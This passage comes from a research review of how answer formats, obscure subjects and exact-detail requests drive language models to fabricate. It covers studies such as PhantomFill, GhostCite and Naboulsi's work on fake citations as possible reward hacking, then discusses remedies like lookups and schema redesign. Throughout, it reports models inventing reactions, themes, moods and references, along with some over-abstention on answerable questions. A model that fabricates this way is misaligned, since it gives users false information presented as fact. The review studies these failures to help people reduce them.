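In the main test, the schema was only part of the prompt, so a model could still refuse in prose. Usman therefore reran five of the open models with constrained decoding, which prevents this. These models fabricated in 98–100% of trials without escape values and in 100% with them.

The five models made 200 attempts with escape values available. They never used one for the sentiment, the themes or the representative reaction, but they did 12 times for a fourth field, on how controversial the post was. Usman argues that these models can produce the escape value but don't use it when that would mean not giving an answer.

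The evidence for that explanation is thin. Nine of the 12 uses came from Qwen 2.5 7B and three from Llama 3.1 8B, and the other three models never used an escape value. Guessing how controversial a post is may also be harder than guessing the sentiment from a large number of likes. The test does show that adding an escape value to a schema isn't enough to make small models use it.

It leaves out the models for which enforcement would matter most. Haiku and Opus mostly avoided fabrication by abandoning the form, which a constrained decoder would prevent. These results don't show whether the two models would then use some other honest entry or start inventing reactions, as GPT-5.5 did.

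### An instruction not to guess

Usman also tested whether an instruction could counteract the form. The model was instructed not to infer sentiment and to say so when there was no information about reactions. The same instruction had cut fabrication from 39% to 4% in an earlier version of the task with prose answers.

On the form without escape values, four of the six models tested (GPT-5.5, Llama 3.1 8B and both Gemma 4 models) fabricated every time, with or without the instruction. Opus rarely fabricated in either case. With the instruction, Phi-4's fabrication rate fell from 100% to 0% because it entered null in every field. It could do this only because no software was enforcing the schema.

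Each model had only ten trials with the instruction. A result of ten out of ten is compatible with a true rate as low as 72%, so the instruction may have had a modest effect that the test missed. Even so, if the clinic's developers write "do not guess" in the prompt and test the model in a chat, they may see honest answers that disappear once the same model has to fill in the form.

### Closed lists and quotations

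Usman gave the four commercial models a second set of inputs, the 20 support tickets for untranscribed calls. GPT-5.5 again fabricated nothing in prose or on the form with escape values, but it fabricated details on every form without them.

| Field | Type | Fabricated by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's mood | Closed list | 20 of 20 |
| Main complaints | List with a minimum length | 3 of 20 |
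| Representative quotation | Free text | 0 of 20 |

A form counts as fabricated if it contains at least one invented entry, so the rate for whole forms is 100% even though GPT-5.5 invented only 23 of the 60 entries. The paper's abstract states that the model invents customer quotations, but in this test it wrote that no quotation was available.

Usman concludes that models fabricate mostly in fields that can't hold a disclaimer, and counts closed lists and lists with a minimum length among those fields. The results support this for closed lists. But GPT-5.5 avoided inventing complaints on 17 of the 20 forms, so a required list of free-text entries apparently still lets a model answer honestly.

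Some entries in the closed list were arguably weak inferences that the form presents as facts, rather than fabrications. GPT-5.5 gave the mood as "frustrated" on a high-priority ticket from a customer who had already made contact three times, and a human agent might well make the same guess. A large number of likes is also some evidence that people approved of a post. But this doesn't explain the themes GPT-5.5 listed for replies it had never seen, because a count of likes doesn't show what people wrote.

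### Refusals that break the form

The Claude models behaved very differently from one another on the posts. On the form without escape values, Haiku refused all 40 times and explained in prose why it couldn't fill in the fields honestly. Sonnet fabricated on 90% of forms. In 53 trials, Opus broke the format 39 times, fabricated seven times and gave an honest answer in valid JSON seven times.

On the support tickets, Haiku, Sonnet and Opus did not fabricate details in any format. Given the strictest form, Haiku and Sonnet refused in prose every time, and Opus returned its own "insufficient data" object. When Usman included the transcripts, all four commercial models filled in every field correctly, so the models had refused because the evidence was missing, not because they were generally reluctant to fill in forms.

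Sonnet therefore invented a crowd's reactions but not a customer's. Usman suggests that safety training may treat inventing one person's words as more harmful than inventing a summary of public opinion. The ticket form also calls for a word-for-word quotation, which makes the missing transcript hard to overlook. Whatever the reason, a model's fabrication rate on one form poorly predicts its rate on another, so the clinic would have to test its own form.

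Usman also argues that resistance to fabrication comes from training rather than size, because the smallest Claude model refused and the middle one didn't. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on three models, and Anthropic hasn't described their training in enough detail to check it.

A low fabrication rate can also mean that the system doesn't work. Haiku had a 0% fabrication rate on the form without escape values, but all 40 attempts failed to produce a form. GPT-5.5 had the same rate on the form with escape values, and it produced 40 valid forms that correctly recorded the lack of evidence. No other combination of model and format avoided both fabrication and format errors.

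### How much weight the results can bear

PhantomFill has one author and uses artificial inputs on two subjects, with 10 to 53 trials per condition. The inputs are also extreme, because they contain no evidence for any of the scored fields. A trial report would contain answers to most of the questions on the clinic's form and leave perhaps one or two open. A model may detect a missing answer more or less easily when the other fields have answers.

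The results may also depend on hidden system prompts, which the vendors' command-line tools can add. Usman used these tools to run the commercial models and argues that such prompts would make the measured effect smaller, but that isn't certain. GPT-5.5 ran inside Codex, a programming tool whose hidden prompt might well encourage the model to complete tasks and follow formats exactly. This would make the effect look larger than it is without the prompt.

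Even with these limits, small samples or an imperfect judge can't explain a change as large as 2% to 100%. The change is strong evidence that a form without escape values can make a model that usually admits ignorance fabricate every time. It is much less clear how many models this applies to, since only one of the thirteen showed anything close to it.

### Blank fields in real documents

Studies of real documents could show whether the effect also occurs with ordinary forms, but most of them measure something else. Two unrelated benchmarks are called ExtractBench. Ferguson and colleagues published one in February 2026, and Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues published the other in July 2026. The second group works for LlamaIndex, which sells extraction software, and its benchmark ranks one of the company's products first.

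The July benchmark has 370 business documents, including tax returns, invoices and scanned permits. Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues write that the characteristic failure on dense forms is inventing a value for a blank field. In one of their examples, a medical payment notice gives a status for each claim but leaves the status of the individual services blank. A commercial extraction system copied the claim's status into the blank fields.

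They don't report how often models invent values, because their scoring counts invented, wrong and missing values in a single field as the same kind of error. Their results do give a rough upper limit. GPT-5.5, running in Codex and told to use null for anything absent, scored 95.4 out of 100 on dense documents, so errors of all kinds, including invented entries, affected about 5% of the values. This fits GPT-5.5's good record in PhantomFill when escape values were available.

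However, a low error rate across all fields can still mean a high error rate on the blank ones. If 15% of the fields were blank and every error were an invented entry, GPT-5.5 would have filled in about 30% of the blanks.

Ferguson and colleagues designed their scoring to separate omissions from hallucinations. An omission is a value that appears in the document but not in the output, and a hallucination is a value the output gives when the correct entry is null. But they publish only the share of fields that passed, so readers can't see how many of the failures were hallucinations.

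Their comparison of a schema in the prompt with constrained decoding isolates an effect of the format, but it measures validity and accuracy and does not count omissions and inventions separately. With constrained decoding, the number of valid outputs from 210 extractions fell from 107 to 77, mostly because the providers rejected the résumé schema, which had produced 26 valid outputs when it was in the prompt. Separate counts under the two conditions would have tested on real documents what Usman tested on artificial ones.

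Models can also add unsupported details to a field when the source contains the answer. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an entry that reads "American country music artist" when the source supports only "country music artist". The entry passes every schema check. Because the benchmark's documents contain the answers, it can't show what models do when the source has no answer for a field.

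### Unclear use of "not documented"

An escape value helps only if models use it consistently. In *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction*, Murin (2026) studied this using hospital discharge summaries from 6,500 patients. GPT-5.4 nano filled in 17 fields for each summary, such as whether the patient had a kidney injury or a referral for heart rehabilitation. Each field allowed "yes", "no" or "not documented", and three prompts described the same schema in different words.

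The prompts produced 24,523 disagreements. In 68.6% of them, one prompt led to "no" and another to "not documented". A further 29.4% were between "yes" and "not documented", and only 1.9% were between "yes" and "no". So most disagreements were about whether the doctor had ruled something out or hadn't mentioned it, and few were direct contradictions about whether it had happened.

If a report doesn't discuss side effects, entering "no" for them on the clinic's form would be a fabrication. A similar problem appeared in the mental status field, where one of the prompts more often led the model to record a patient as mentally intact when the summary contained no assessment.

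Murin had no human reviewers to establish the correct entries, so the study measures how stable the answers are, not how many are false. Murin also merged "no" and "not documented" into one category only after the model had answered. This reduced the number of disagreements to 7,688, but merging categories automatically removes disagreements between them. The model might behave differently if the form offered only two choices from the start.

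### Changing the evidence instead of the format

In *EviBench*, Shan, Zhuo and colleagues (2026) kept the format fixed and varied the evidence. They wrote 3,182 questions about products in shopping livestreams, then removed some of the images, video and text or edited the text to contradict other sources. The models filled in a form that always let them abstain. Abstention was correct for 668 questions, and the other 2,514 had enough evidence for an answer.

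| Model | Abstained when it should | Abstained when it shouldn't |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0% | 16.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.6% | 20.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.0% | 19.9% |
| TLive-Omni-9B | 55.7% | 32.8% |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 22.6% | 27.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 15.9% | 26.2% |

GPT-5.5 answered about 20 questions when it should have abstained, but declined about 407 that it could have answered. A clinic that mainly wants to avoid false DOIs may find this acceptable. The two Qwen models abstained fairly often, unlike most of the open models in PhantomFill. But they abstained more often when there was enough evidence than when there wasn't, so their abstentions were a misleading sign of missing evidence.

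These five studies therefore answer different questions.

| Study | What it varied | Does it isolate the format's effect on fabrication? |
|---|---|---|
| Usman | Answer format | Yes, on artificial inputs |
| Ferguson and colleagues | Schema in the prompt or enforced by software | No, only the effect on validity and accuracy |
| Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues | Documents and extraction systems | No |
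| Murin | Prompt wording, model size and, afterwards, the categories | No |
| Shan and colleagues | Available evidence | No |

### Requests for a fixed number of items

Asking for a fixed number of items can put similar pressure on a model, even without a schema. Suppose the clinician asks for ten trials of apps for body dysmorphic disorder and the model can recall only four. If it lists ten different trials on that subject, it has to guess at least six of them. To avoid guessing, it must stop early, repeat itself or include real trials of something else.

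Two earlier results fit this account. GPT-4o gave fewer than the 20 references requested on digital treatments for body dysmorphic disorder, and the cardiology references that ChatGPT-5 invented all came late in its lists. But unlike *GhostCite*, neither study varied the number of references while keeping the topic fixed.

PhantomFill can't isolate the effect of a quota either, because its strictest form both added a minimum number of themes and removed the escape values. Keeping the escape values and varying only the minimum would show how much the quota matters.

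### Multiple choice with no good option

A multiple-choice question, like a closed list, can include an escape value such as "none of the above". *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested 28 models on questions from MMLU, a widely used exam for language models. Performance dropped by 30–50% when "none of the above" was the correct answer, even for larger models. The drop was 14.6% in mathematics and 48.1% in business ethics. One likely reason is that a model can work out the answer to a mathematics problem and see that it isn't among the options, while in ethics it can only compare options that all sound reasonable.

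EviBench required models to choose one of four candidate responses even when they also abstained. Shan and colleagues report that the open models chose correctly only 6–19% of the time when the evidence was both incomplete and contradictory. Random choice would have been right 25% of the time, so these models must have favored particular wrong responses. The correct response in such cases presumably declines to settle the question, and the favored wrong ones probably give a definite answer.

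Both results show that models can choose a concrete option even when an honest one is clearly offered. Neither compares the same questions with and without an honest option, so they don't measure how much more models would fabricate without one.

### Very short answers

A length limit can leave a model too little space to correct a mistake in the question. Phare, a 2025 benchmark from the testing company Giskard, compared models under different system instructions. Instructions to be concise made most of the models less reliable, and in the worst cases cut their resistance to hallucination by 20%. According to Giskard, this happens because a model needs more words to rebut a false claim than to accept it.

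This applies less to the clinician's missing DOI, because "I don't know" is shorter than any DOI. In PhantomFill, two to four sentences were enough for GPT-5.5 to say that it had no information about the replies. Brevity is more dangerous when the question has a false premise, for example if the clinician asks for the results of a trial that never took place.

Letting models answer in free text does not guarantee that they will abstain either. AbstentionBench (Kirichenko et al., 2025) tested 20 models this way on 20 sets of questions that often had no good answer, for example because they were too vague or rested on a false premise. The models often failed to abstain, and training for step-by-step reasoning reduced abstention by 24% on average. Part of what looks like format pressure on a form may therefore be a general tendency to answer, which can be detected only by comparing answers on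 the form with answers in prose.

### Tool calls with missing arguments

A model that lacks a value for a tool call can ask the user for it, an honest option that forms usually don't offer. When2Call, a 2025 benchmark by Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara, tests whether models recognise when to ask. For each request, the model can call a tool, ask for more information, say that the available tools can't help, or answer directly. The researchers found that even leading tool-calling models had considerable room for improvement.

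A wrong choice on this test isn't always a fabrication, since a model can also err by asking for something it already has or by declining a task it could do. The test also always includes a follow-up question among the options, so it doesn't measure what happens when a developer makes the tool call compulsory. Researchers could measure that by giving a model the same incomplete requests with and without the option to ask, and comparing how often it makes up the missing values.

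## How the three risk factors combine

The clinician's request for a DOI combines a sparse literature, an exact detail and a required field. By the chain rule, the probability of a fabricated answer is the product of three probabilities: that the model lacks the fact, that it then answers anyway, and that this answer is wrong. Raising one of them therefore does more harm when the other two are high.

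The figures in this example are invented. Suppose a model lacks the answer to 5% of questions about depression trials and 60% of questions about body dysmorphic disorder trials. When it lacks an answer, it guesses 30% of the time in prose and always when filling in a required field. Its guesses are wrong 70% of the time on a coarse question, such as whether a trial was published before, during or after the pandemic, and practically always for a DOI.

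| Detail requested | Depression, prose | Depression, required field | Body dysmorphic disorder, prose | Body dysmorphic disorder, required field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse date | 1% | 3.5% | 13% | 42% |
| DOI | 1.5% | 5% | 18% | 60% |

The rate in the top left is 1%. The sparse subject alone raises it by about 11.6 percentage points, the required field alone by 2.5 and the DOI alone by 0.5. Adding all three increases to the 1% would give about 16%, but the rate with all three factors together is 60%. The required field more than triples the rate in every case, so it adds more points when the rate is already high, from 2.5 for a coarse date in a depression trial to 42 for a DOI in the clinician's own field.

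In practice, one factor can change more than one term. If the model knows the years of most depression trials but doesn't know 30% of their DOIs, a required DOI field produces 30% false answers, not 5%. Asking for an exact detail can also make a model more cautious when it is free to abstain, as gpt-4.1-mini was with DOIs in Boudourides' test. If the model guessed only 10% of the DOIs it didn't know, the rate of false answers in prose for body dysmorphic disorder would be 6%, and a required field would multiply it by ten. But a required field makes no difference for a model that always guesses, as most of the small open models did in Usman's test.

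### GhostCite: all three factors at once

*GhostCite*, published in February 2026, tested 13 models on a task that combines all three factors. Each prompt named one of 40 fields of computer science and an example paper, and asked for 10, 20 or 30 related references as JSON. Each reference had to include the authors, title, venue and year, but the link and DOI could be null. The instructions were to return exactly the requested number of references and never an empty list.

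Software searched for each title in research databases and on the web, and counted a reference as valid if it found a close match. When the researchers checked 400 valid and 400 invalid references by hand, they found that the software was right about all the valid ones and 392 of the invalid ones. But it checked only titles, so a reference with a real title but made-up authors or DOI passed. The test therefore counts invented papers but misses most of the wrong details that Rao and Callison-Burch counted.

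Of the 331,809 references the researchers could extract, 50.3% were invalid. The rate ranged from 14.2% for DeepSeek V3.1 to 94.9% for Hunyuan-A13B, with Claude Sonnet 4 at 21.8%, GPT-5 at 50.9% and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 59.5%. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages are a poor guide to current models.

| Field | Invalid references, all models |
|---|---|
| Digital libraries | 80.2% |
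| Other computer science | 75.4% |
| Networking and internet architecture | 73.4% |
| Emerging technologies | 69.4% |
| Cryptography and security | 60.0% |
| Artificial intelligence | 57.3% |
| Robotics | 52.2% |
| Machine learning | 41.9% |
| Computer vision | 33.6% |
| Computational complexity | 32.2% |
| Data structures and algorithms | 29.8% |
| Social and information networks | 29.3% |
| Computation and language | 28.8% |

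These are 13 of the 40 fields, including the highest and lowest ranked. The ranking doesn't simply follow the size of the literature, since models did much worse in artificial intelligence, which has a huge literature, than in computational complexity. Models also differed greatly within a field. In hardware architecture, 8.6% of DeepSeek's references were invalid, compared with 99.2% of Grok 4 Fast's.

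The example papers may explain part of the ranking. Every reference Grok gave for artificial intelligence was invalid, and the researchers found that it had assembled most of them from the example material. In computation and language, the real paper that models cited most often was the famous one that introduced retrieval-augmented generation. In networking, it was a narrow paper about routing traffic in satellite networks. If the examples in some fields were as obscure as the satellite paper, the models had a harder task there, however well they knew the field as a whole.

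Other results fit the idea that models run out of papers they can recall. When the researchers repeated a prompt, real titles recurred far more often than invented ones. For DeepSeek, about 58% of valid references repeated a title it had already given, compared with 23% of invalid ones. The invalid share also rose from 27.6% among references dated 2000 to 98.8% among those dated 2025, and the models had little chance to learn papers from 2025. But the models supplied these dates themselves, so the trend may partly reflect a tendency to give invented papers recent dates.

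### Is missing knowledge the whole explanation?

*GhostCite* also varied the number of references and switched web search and step-by-step reasoning on and off. Neither change had a consistent effect across models. It concludes that the problem comes from a fundamental limit of the models' bibliographic knowledge, not from how people prompt them or how many references they request.

The finding on search is weak evidence for this. The researchers switched search and reasoning on together, so opposite effects could have cancelled out. They also used a third-party service, and warn that its settings may not have activated the vendors' own tools. The invalid share moved by less than one percentage point in nine of the 13 models, which would be surprising if they had been reading search results. GPT-5's invalid share rose from 42.5% to 59.0%.

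*GhostCite*'s result on the number of references conflicts with an experiment by Chen and colleagues, which asked for 5, 10 or 15 references on the same topics. Title accuracy fell with each increase in all nine models, from an average of 45% to 30%. If the models supplied every reference requested, going from 5 references to 15 added an average of about 2.3 correct titles. Accuracy was highest for the first two references in a list. Chen and colleagues tested smaller open models, and *GhostCite* started at ten references, so the two results may not be directly comparable.

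A bigger problem is that *GhostCite* never varied the format. Every prompt required a full list, which pushed every model towards answering whether or not it knew enough papers. Because all the models faced this requirement, comparing them can't show how much it raised their invalid rates. Refusing in prose would not have lowered a model's invalid rate, because the researchers excluded any output that wasn't valid JSON.

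Usman's test did vary the format, and GPT-5.5's fabrication rate went from 2% to 100% with the same input. A required count can also have its own effect. *Padding to k* (2026) gave open models documents that contained some genuine items, varied the minimum number the schema required, and found that the models padded their lists. A model that can't name thirty real papers could return fewer, so missing knowledge alone doesn't explain why it returns thirty.

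### Known and obscure works under different prompts

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) comes closest to a direct test of how the three factors combine, as it varied both the works and the request. It used 900 questions about US court cases, academic papers and medical research. A third concerned well-known works, a third real works with few citations, and a third had no correct source. Twelve versions of the open models Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2, taken from different stages of training, answered each question under four prompts.

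The first prompt contained only the question. The second asked for at least two academic citations with authors, year, title, and venue or DOI. The third told the model to admit uncertainty instead of guessing at a source, and the fourth asked for a longer answer but didn't mention sources. The table shows the share of responses with at least one fabricated reference.

| Works | Bare question | Citations requested | Uncertainty allowed | Longer answer |
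|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well known | 16% | 45% | 11% | 14% |
| Obscure | 29% | 51% | 8% | 30% |
| Non-existent | 55% | 61% | 14% | 68% |

Asking for citations nearly tripled fabrication on well-known works. The models knew the same things under every prompt, so missing knowledge was not the only cause. Rarity also mattered, since with the bare question the models fabricated almost twice as much for obscure works as for well-known ones.

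Allowing uncertainty helped most where the models were most likely to lack the answer, as the identity predicts. It cut fabrication by about three-quarters for obscure and non-existent works and by less than a third for well-known ones.

The request for citations had the opposite pattern, multiplying the rate by 2.8 for well-known works, 1.7 for obscure ones and 1.1 for non-existent ones. One likely reason is that the models already fabricated so often about non-existent works that the rate had less room to rise. Another is that the request called for two citations. A model that can correctly cite one famous paper still has to supply a second, and a single false reference makes the whole response count as fabricated. In a larger set of fifteen models, adjusting for the number of citations greatly reduced the extra effect of the request on post-trained models, but didn't remove it.

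Naboulsi can't tell whether training rewarded the models for false citations or just taught them to do what users ask. Either would make a model more likely to answer when it doesn't know. The percentages are rough because an AI judge with web search labeled the references as real or fabricated. When Naboulsi checked a sample by hand, about a fifth of the references labeled fabricated existed. The models are also much weaker than current commercial ones.

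### Why the factors are hard to separate

Outside experiments, the three factors often occur together. Obscure works tend to have incomplete records, so a scorer may mistake a real work for a fabricated one. In Naboulsi's data, the checks were inconclusive for 9.4% of references on legal questions, compared with about 0.1% on academic and medical ones. A small trial might exist as a conference abstract, a preprint and a journal article, each with a different title. If the scorer has a record of only the article, it may mark a correct reference to the preprint as false.

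The records can also be wrong. *GhostCite* checked 2.2 million references in 56,381 conference papers on AI and computer security and found 739 that were invalid. The share of papers with at least one invalid reference rose from an average of 0.89% in 2020–2024 to 1.61% in 2025. Some of these errors have nothing to do with AI. Sixteen papers gave the same wrong title for a paper on a method called AugMix, apparently because a website's citation button supplied it. A model that learned the title from those papers could repeat it without inventing anything.

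Exact identifiers can be rare even when their subject is common. Born, Kambhatla and colleagues (2026), in *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies*, asked three commercial models to label phrases in hospital notes with codes from SNOMED CT, a standard catalogue of clinical concepts. Without a lookup tool, 11–19% of the codes they gave weren't in the current US edition. How often a concept appears in hospital notes barely predicted whether a model would invent its code (correlation −0.04). Some of the worst results were for abbreviations of routine blood measurements, such as MCV. Doctors often write "MCV" but presumably almost never write the code beside it, so the code can be rare in training data.

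Format may also have had an effect in the same experiment. When the models selected which phrases to label, they could skip any they couldn't code correctly. When Born and colleagues supplied the phrases and required a code for each, the share of non-existent codes rose in all three models, from 10.9% to 13.6% for Claude Opus 4.6 and by less for the others. But the phrases differed between the two conditions, so the format may not be the cause. Born and colleagues work for a company that sells a competing product, but anyone with the catalogue can check whether a code exists.

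A citation style is also a form, even in ordinary prose. If the clinician asks for a reference in APA style, the model has to supply authors, a year, a title, a journal, page numbers and usually a DOI. The request therefore requires a more exact answer and creates slots to fill. Chen and colleagues found no difference between eight citation styles, but they collected all eight in the same five-field JSON schema. Their result shows that the name of the style made little difference, but they didn't test whether the number of slots matters.

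### Has anyone varied the factors independently?

There seems to be no study that varies all three factors independently. Several vary one or two of them, or change two together.

| Study | Coverage of the subject | Exactness of the detail | Format |
|---|---|---|---|
| *GhostCite* | Varies by field, along with the example paper | Scores only titles | Number of references only |
| Naboulsi | Well-known, obscure and non-existent works | Changes together with the format | Changes together with exactness |
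| Chen and colleagues | Not controlled | Five fields per reference | Number of references and citation style |
| Born and colleagues | Measured, not controlled | Always an exact code | Free choice of phrases, or a code for every phrase |
| Usman | Not varied | Not varied separately | Prose and two kinds of form |

Naboulsi's experiment comes closest, but its request for citations changed the number of references, the details required and the style at once. Naser compared disciplines, as well as requests for recent and important papers, but both comparisons mainly concern how well a model has learned the literature.

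*Wrong with Confidence* (2026) combines specialist and general questions with prompts that leave out what the question is about. Models got 57.4% of specialist questions wrong, compared with 34.0% of general ones. Leaving out the subject raised the error rate among attempted answers from 39.1% to 52.0%. But this makes the question ambiguous, which is different from asking for a less detailed answer.

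Such an experiment could be easier to run with invented subjects than with rare ones, since nobody would have to check whether they appear in the training data. *PhantomBench* (2026) reports that models behave much the same way with both. But the two may not be interchangeable, because in Naboulsi's results the bare question led to fabrication in 55% of responses about non-existent works and only 29% of those about obscure ones.

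Researchers could run a full test by asking models for the year and the DOI of real trials, half famous and half obscure. The models would answer in prose, in a form that accepts null and in a form that doesn't, which makes twelve conditions. If the factors only multiply, as in the invented example, switching from prose to the stricter form should multiply the rate of false DOIs by the same amount for famous and obscure trials.

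## Ways to lower each risk, and how well they work

A model gives a false answer from ignorance only if it lacks the fact, answers anyway and guesses wrong. Search and database lookup can supply the missing fact. Better forms and scoring rules make the model more likely to decline to answer when it lacks the fact, and less specific wording makes a guess less likely to be wrong.

Combining remedies can lower the risk further because the probabilities multiply. Suppose again that the model lacks 60% of the DOIs the clinician asks for and invents all of the missing ones because the field is required. A lookup that finds 90% of the missing DOIs would cut the share of false answers from 60% to 6%. Allowing blanks instead would cut it to 18% if the model left the field blank for 70% of the DOIs it lacked. Using both would cut it to 1.8%, provided the model is as likely to leave the field blank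 after a failed search as it is without one.

### Keeping, coarsening or dropping a claim

*Answer Only as Precisely as Justified* describes a method that edits a finished draft one claim at a time:

1. A model writes a draft from the question and the available evidence.
2. Software splits the draft into separate claims and writes a coarser version of each.
3. A scorer rates, from 0 to 1, how well the evidence supports each version.
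4. A selector keeps the original claim if its score passes one threshold. If not, it uses the coarser version if that passes a second threshold, and otherwise drops the claim.

If a draft dates a trial to March 2021 and the evidence shows only the year, the selector should leave "2021".

The simplest version of the method uses fixed thresholds of 0.78 for the original claim and 0.58 for the coarser one. The main version sets its thresholds using a separate set of claims whose support is already known. A pair of thresholds qualifies only if, with 95% confidence, fewer than 10% of the claims it lets through are unsupported. Even with no unsupported claims among them, a pair must let through at least 29 claims to meet this standard, so a clinic with 20 test claims couldn't use the main version.

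Among the qualifying pairs, the software picks the one with the highest score. A supported original claim scores 1 point, a supported coarse claim 0.6, an omitted claim 0 and an unsupported claim −1. If *p* is the probability that the original is supported and *q* is the probability that the coarser version is, they score 2*p* − 1 and 1.6*q* − 1 points on average. The coarser version scores better than omitting the claim when *q* is above 0.625, and the original scores better than the coarser version when *p* is above 0.8*q*.

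The largest test used GPT-5.4's answers to the 2,280 prompts in LongFact, which call for long factual answers. In the "specificity kept" score, an original claim counts as 1 and a coarse one as 0.6.

| Policy | Claims kept | Share of these supported | Specificity kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited draft | 11,705 | 92.3% | 100% |
| Keep or withhold the whole answer | 7,365 | 98.3% | 62.9% |
| Keep or drop each claim | 10,823 | 98.8% | 92.5% |
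| Keep, coarsen or drop, fixed thresholds | 10,948 | 99.3% | 86.3% |
| Keep, coarsen or drop, chosen thresholds | 11,085 | 98.7% | 93.8% |

With chosen thresholds, the method raised support from 0.923 to 0.987, cut unsupported claims from about 900 to 150, and kept 94% of the specificity. Simply deleting doubtful claims did almost as well. The published figures imply that both policies left about 10,820 claims at full detail, and that coarsening added back only about 260 vaguer ones, of which roughly 17 were unsupported.

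Even a perfect selector could have fixed only about 250 of the 900 unsupported claims by making them less specific. The less specific versions of the rest were also unsupported.

The choice of thresholds made a bigger difference. The fixed thresholds dropped or removed detail from about 2,000 more of the original claims than the chosen ones did, but avoided only about 80 more unsupported claims. In a smaller test on questions that combine several facts, GPT-5.4's answers kept 62% of their specificity with fixed thresholds and 90% with chosen ones, with almost the same level of support.

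The paper also warns that a weak system could look trustworthy by being vague. The scoring gives every supported coarse claim 0.6 points, whether it gives a date as a year or only as "recently". The paper recommends reporting how much detail survives alongside how much of it is supported.

The method needs extra processing for every claim, and mistakes in splitting, rewriting or scoring carry through to the final answer. The clinic's form would also need separate fields for the earliest and latest possible year, because a year field that accepts one whole number can't hold a less specific answer such as "2020 or 2021".

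### Looking the answer up

A search engine returns pages, and the model still has to copy the right details from them. With a deterministic lookup, software sends an identifier to a database and gets back the publisher's record, so the model doesn't write any of the fields. Rao and Callison-Burch built a lookup tool called clibib, which retrieves records through the Zotero Translation Server, which draws on databases such as Crossref and PubMed. They tested two ways of using clibib on their BibTeX benchmark.

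In the single-stage version, the model searched the web, called the lookup tool and wrote the entry in one process. In the two-stage version, the model first wrote an entry using only web search. A program then looked up the paper in a database and checked that the record's title was similar to the entry's. Finally, the model revised its entry without tools, taking the database's value for each field and keeping its own only where the record had none.

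Two-stage repair raised the share of fully correct entries from 50.9% to 78.3%. It introduced errors into 0.8% of the fields that had been correct, compared with 4.8% for the single-stage version. The 4.8% covers only GPT-5 and Claude, because Google's interface didn't let Gemini combine its search with another tool. But the rate was also lower with two stages for each of those two models, falling from 4.3% to 1.0% for GPT-5 and from 5.3% to 0.4% for Claude. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that comparing two entries is easier than searching and revising at the same time.

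The two-stage version also looked up most papers by a web address or DOI taken from the benchmark's records, whereas in the single-stage version the model had to find the address or DOI first. This probably explains much of the improvement on values taken from the wrong paper. GPT-5 corrected 57.1% of these in the two-stage version and 15.1% in the single-stage version. A clinician who knows only a trial's title is closer to the single-stage version, in which 69.2% of GPT-5's entries and 70.4% of Claude's were fully correct.

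The benchmark's correct answers also came largely from the Zotero server, so the repaired entries could match them partly because both share a source. But in the three disciplines where Rao and Callison-Burch had checked answers against a second database, field accuracy rose more (9.8 points, compared with 8.0 overall). A shared source is therefore unlikely to explain most of the gain, although the second database didn't cover every paper.

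Single-stage lookup corrected 49.2% of missing values but only 18.1% of fabricated ones, since a model that has identified the wrong paper will look up that paper's details. It also helps to have software write the final text instead of the model. Rao and Callison-Burch cite a 2026 study by Szeider in which 82.7% of entries were perfect when software exported the record directly from a computer science database, compared with 28.2% when the model used web search. The clinic's model could identify the trial, and software could then copy the DOI into the form.

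A paper can be rare in the training data and still be easy to look up. Lookups succeeded for 90.8% of little-cited papers and 89.4% of popular ones. They succeeded less often for recent papers (85.3%) and for papers on artificial intelligence (81.8%), because databases take time to add new work and many workshop papers and preprints have no DOI. The single-stage version raised accuracy by 7.4 points for little-cited papers but only 4.5 points for recent ones, even though the recent ones had far more errors to correct.

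A little-cited trial in a journal that PubMed covers should be easy for the clinician to find, but a conference abstract or a trial published last week may not be. The papers missing from a database can also be ones whose DOIs the model can't supply. If a lookup misses 10% of papers and the model can't supply the DOI for any of them, the lookup reduces the share of requests with no available DOI from 60% to 10%, rather than to the 6% calculated earlier.

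Software can also check links before the reader sees them. Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool that runs the study's own link and archive checks, and let them correct their answers. Confirmed dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The tool couldn't classify 10–20% of links, often because a website blocked automated visits. When the researchers opened 600 such links in a real browser, 11% were dead, so probably another 1–2% of all links were dead but uncounted. The method also depends on the model using the tool's results. In a preliminary test, the smaller GPT-5-nano kept proposing links that the tool had already flagged, and 7.5% of the links in its final answers didn't work. A working link may still lead to a page that doesn't support the claim.

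### Redesigning the form

This version of the clinic's form has an honest entry for every missing value:

```
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "status": {"type": "string",
               "enum": ["usable", "wrong_document", "unreadable"]},
    "title_quote": {"type": ["string", "null"]},
    "title": {"type": ["string", "null"]},
    "year_quote": {"type": ["string", "null"]},
    "year": {"type": ["integer", "null"]},
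    "doi_quote": {"type": ["string", "null"]},
    "doi": {"type": ["string", "null"], "pattern": "^10\\."},
    "sentiment_quote": {"type": ["string", "null"]},
    "sentiment": {"type": "string",
                  "enum": ["positive", "mixed", "negative",
                           "not_stated"]},
    "side_effects_quote": {"type": ["string", "null"]},
    "side_effects_status": {"type": "string",
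                  "enum": ["reported", "none_occurred",
                           "not_discussed"]},
    "side_effects": {"type": "array", "items": {"type": "string"}}
  },
  "required": ["status", "title_quote", "title", "year_quote",
               "year", "doi_quote", "doi", "sentiment_quote",
               "sentiment", "side_effects_quote",
               "side_effects_status", "side_effects"],
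  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

Every field is still required, so a missing field signals a technical fault, while null means the report doesn't give the value. JSON Schema applies the DOI pattern only to text, so null is valid there too. The list of side effects no longer has a minimum length, and a separate field distinguishes a trial that found none from a report that doesn't discuss them.

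The schema puts each quotation before its value because the main vendors' models generate required fields in schema order, so the model has to produce the supporting passage, or null, before the value. A program can then search the report for the quotation and check that the quotation contains the year or DOI. It can't check the sentiment field this way, since a passage can support "positive" without containing the word.

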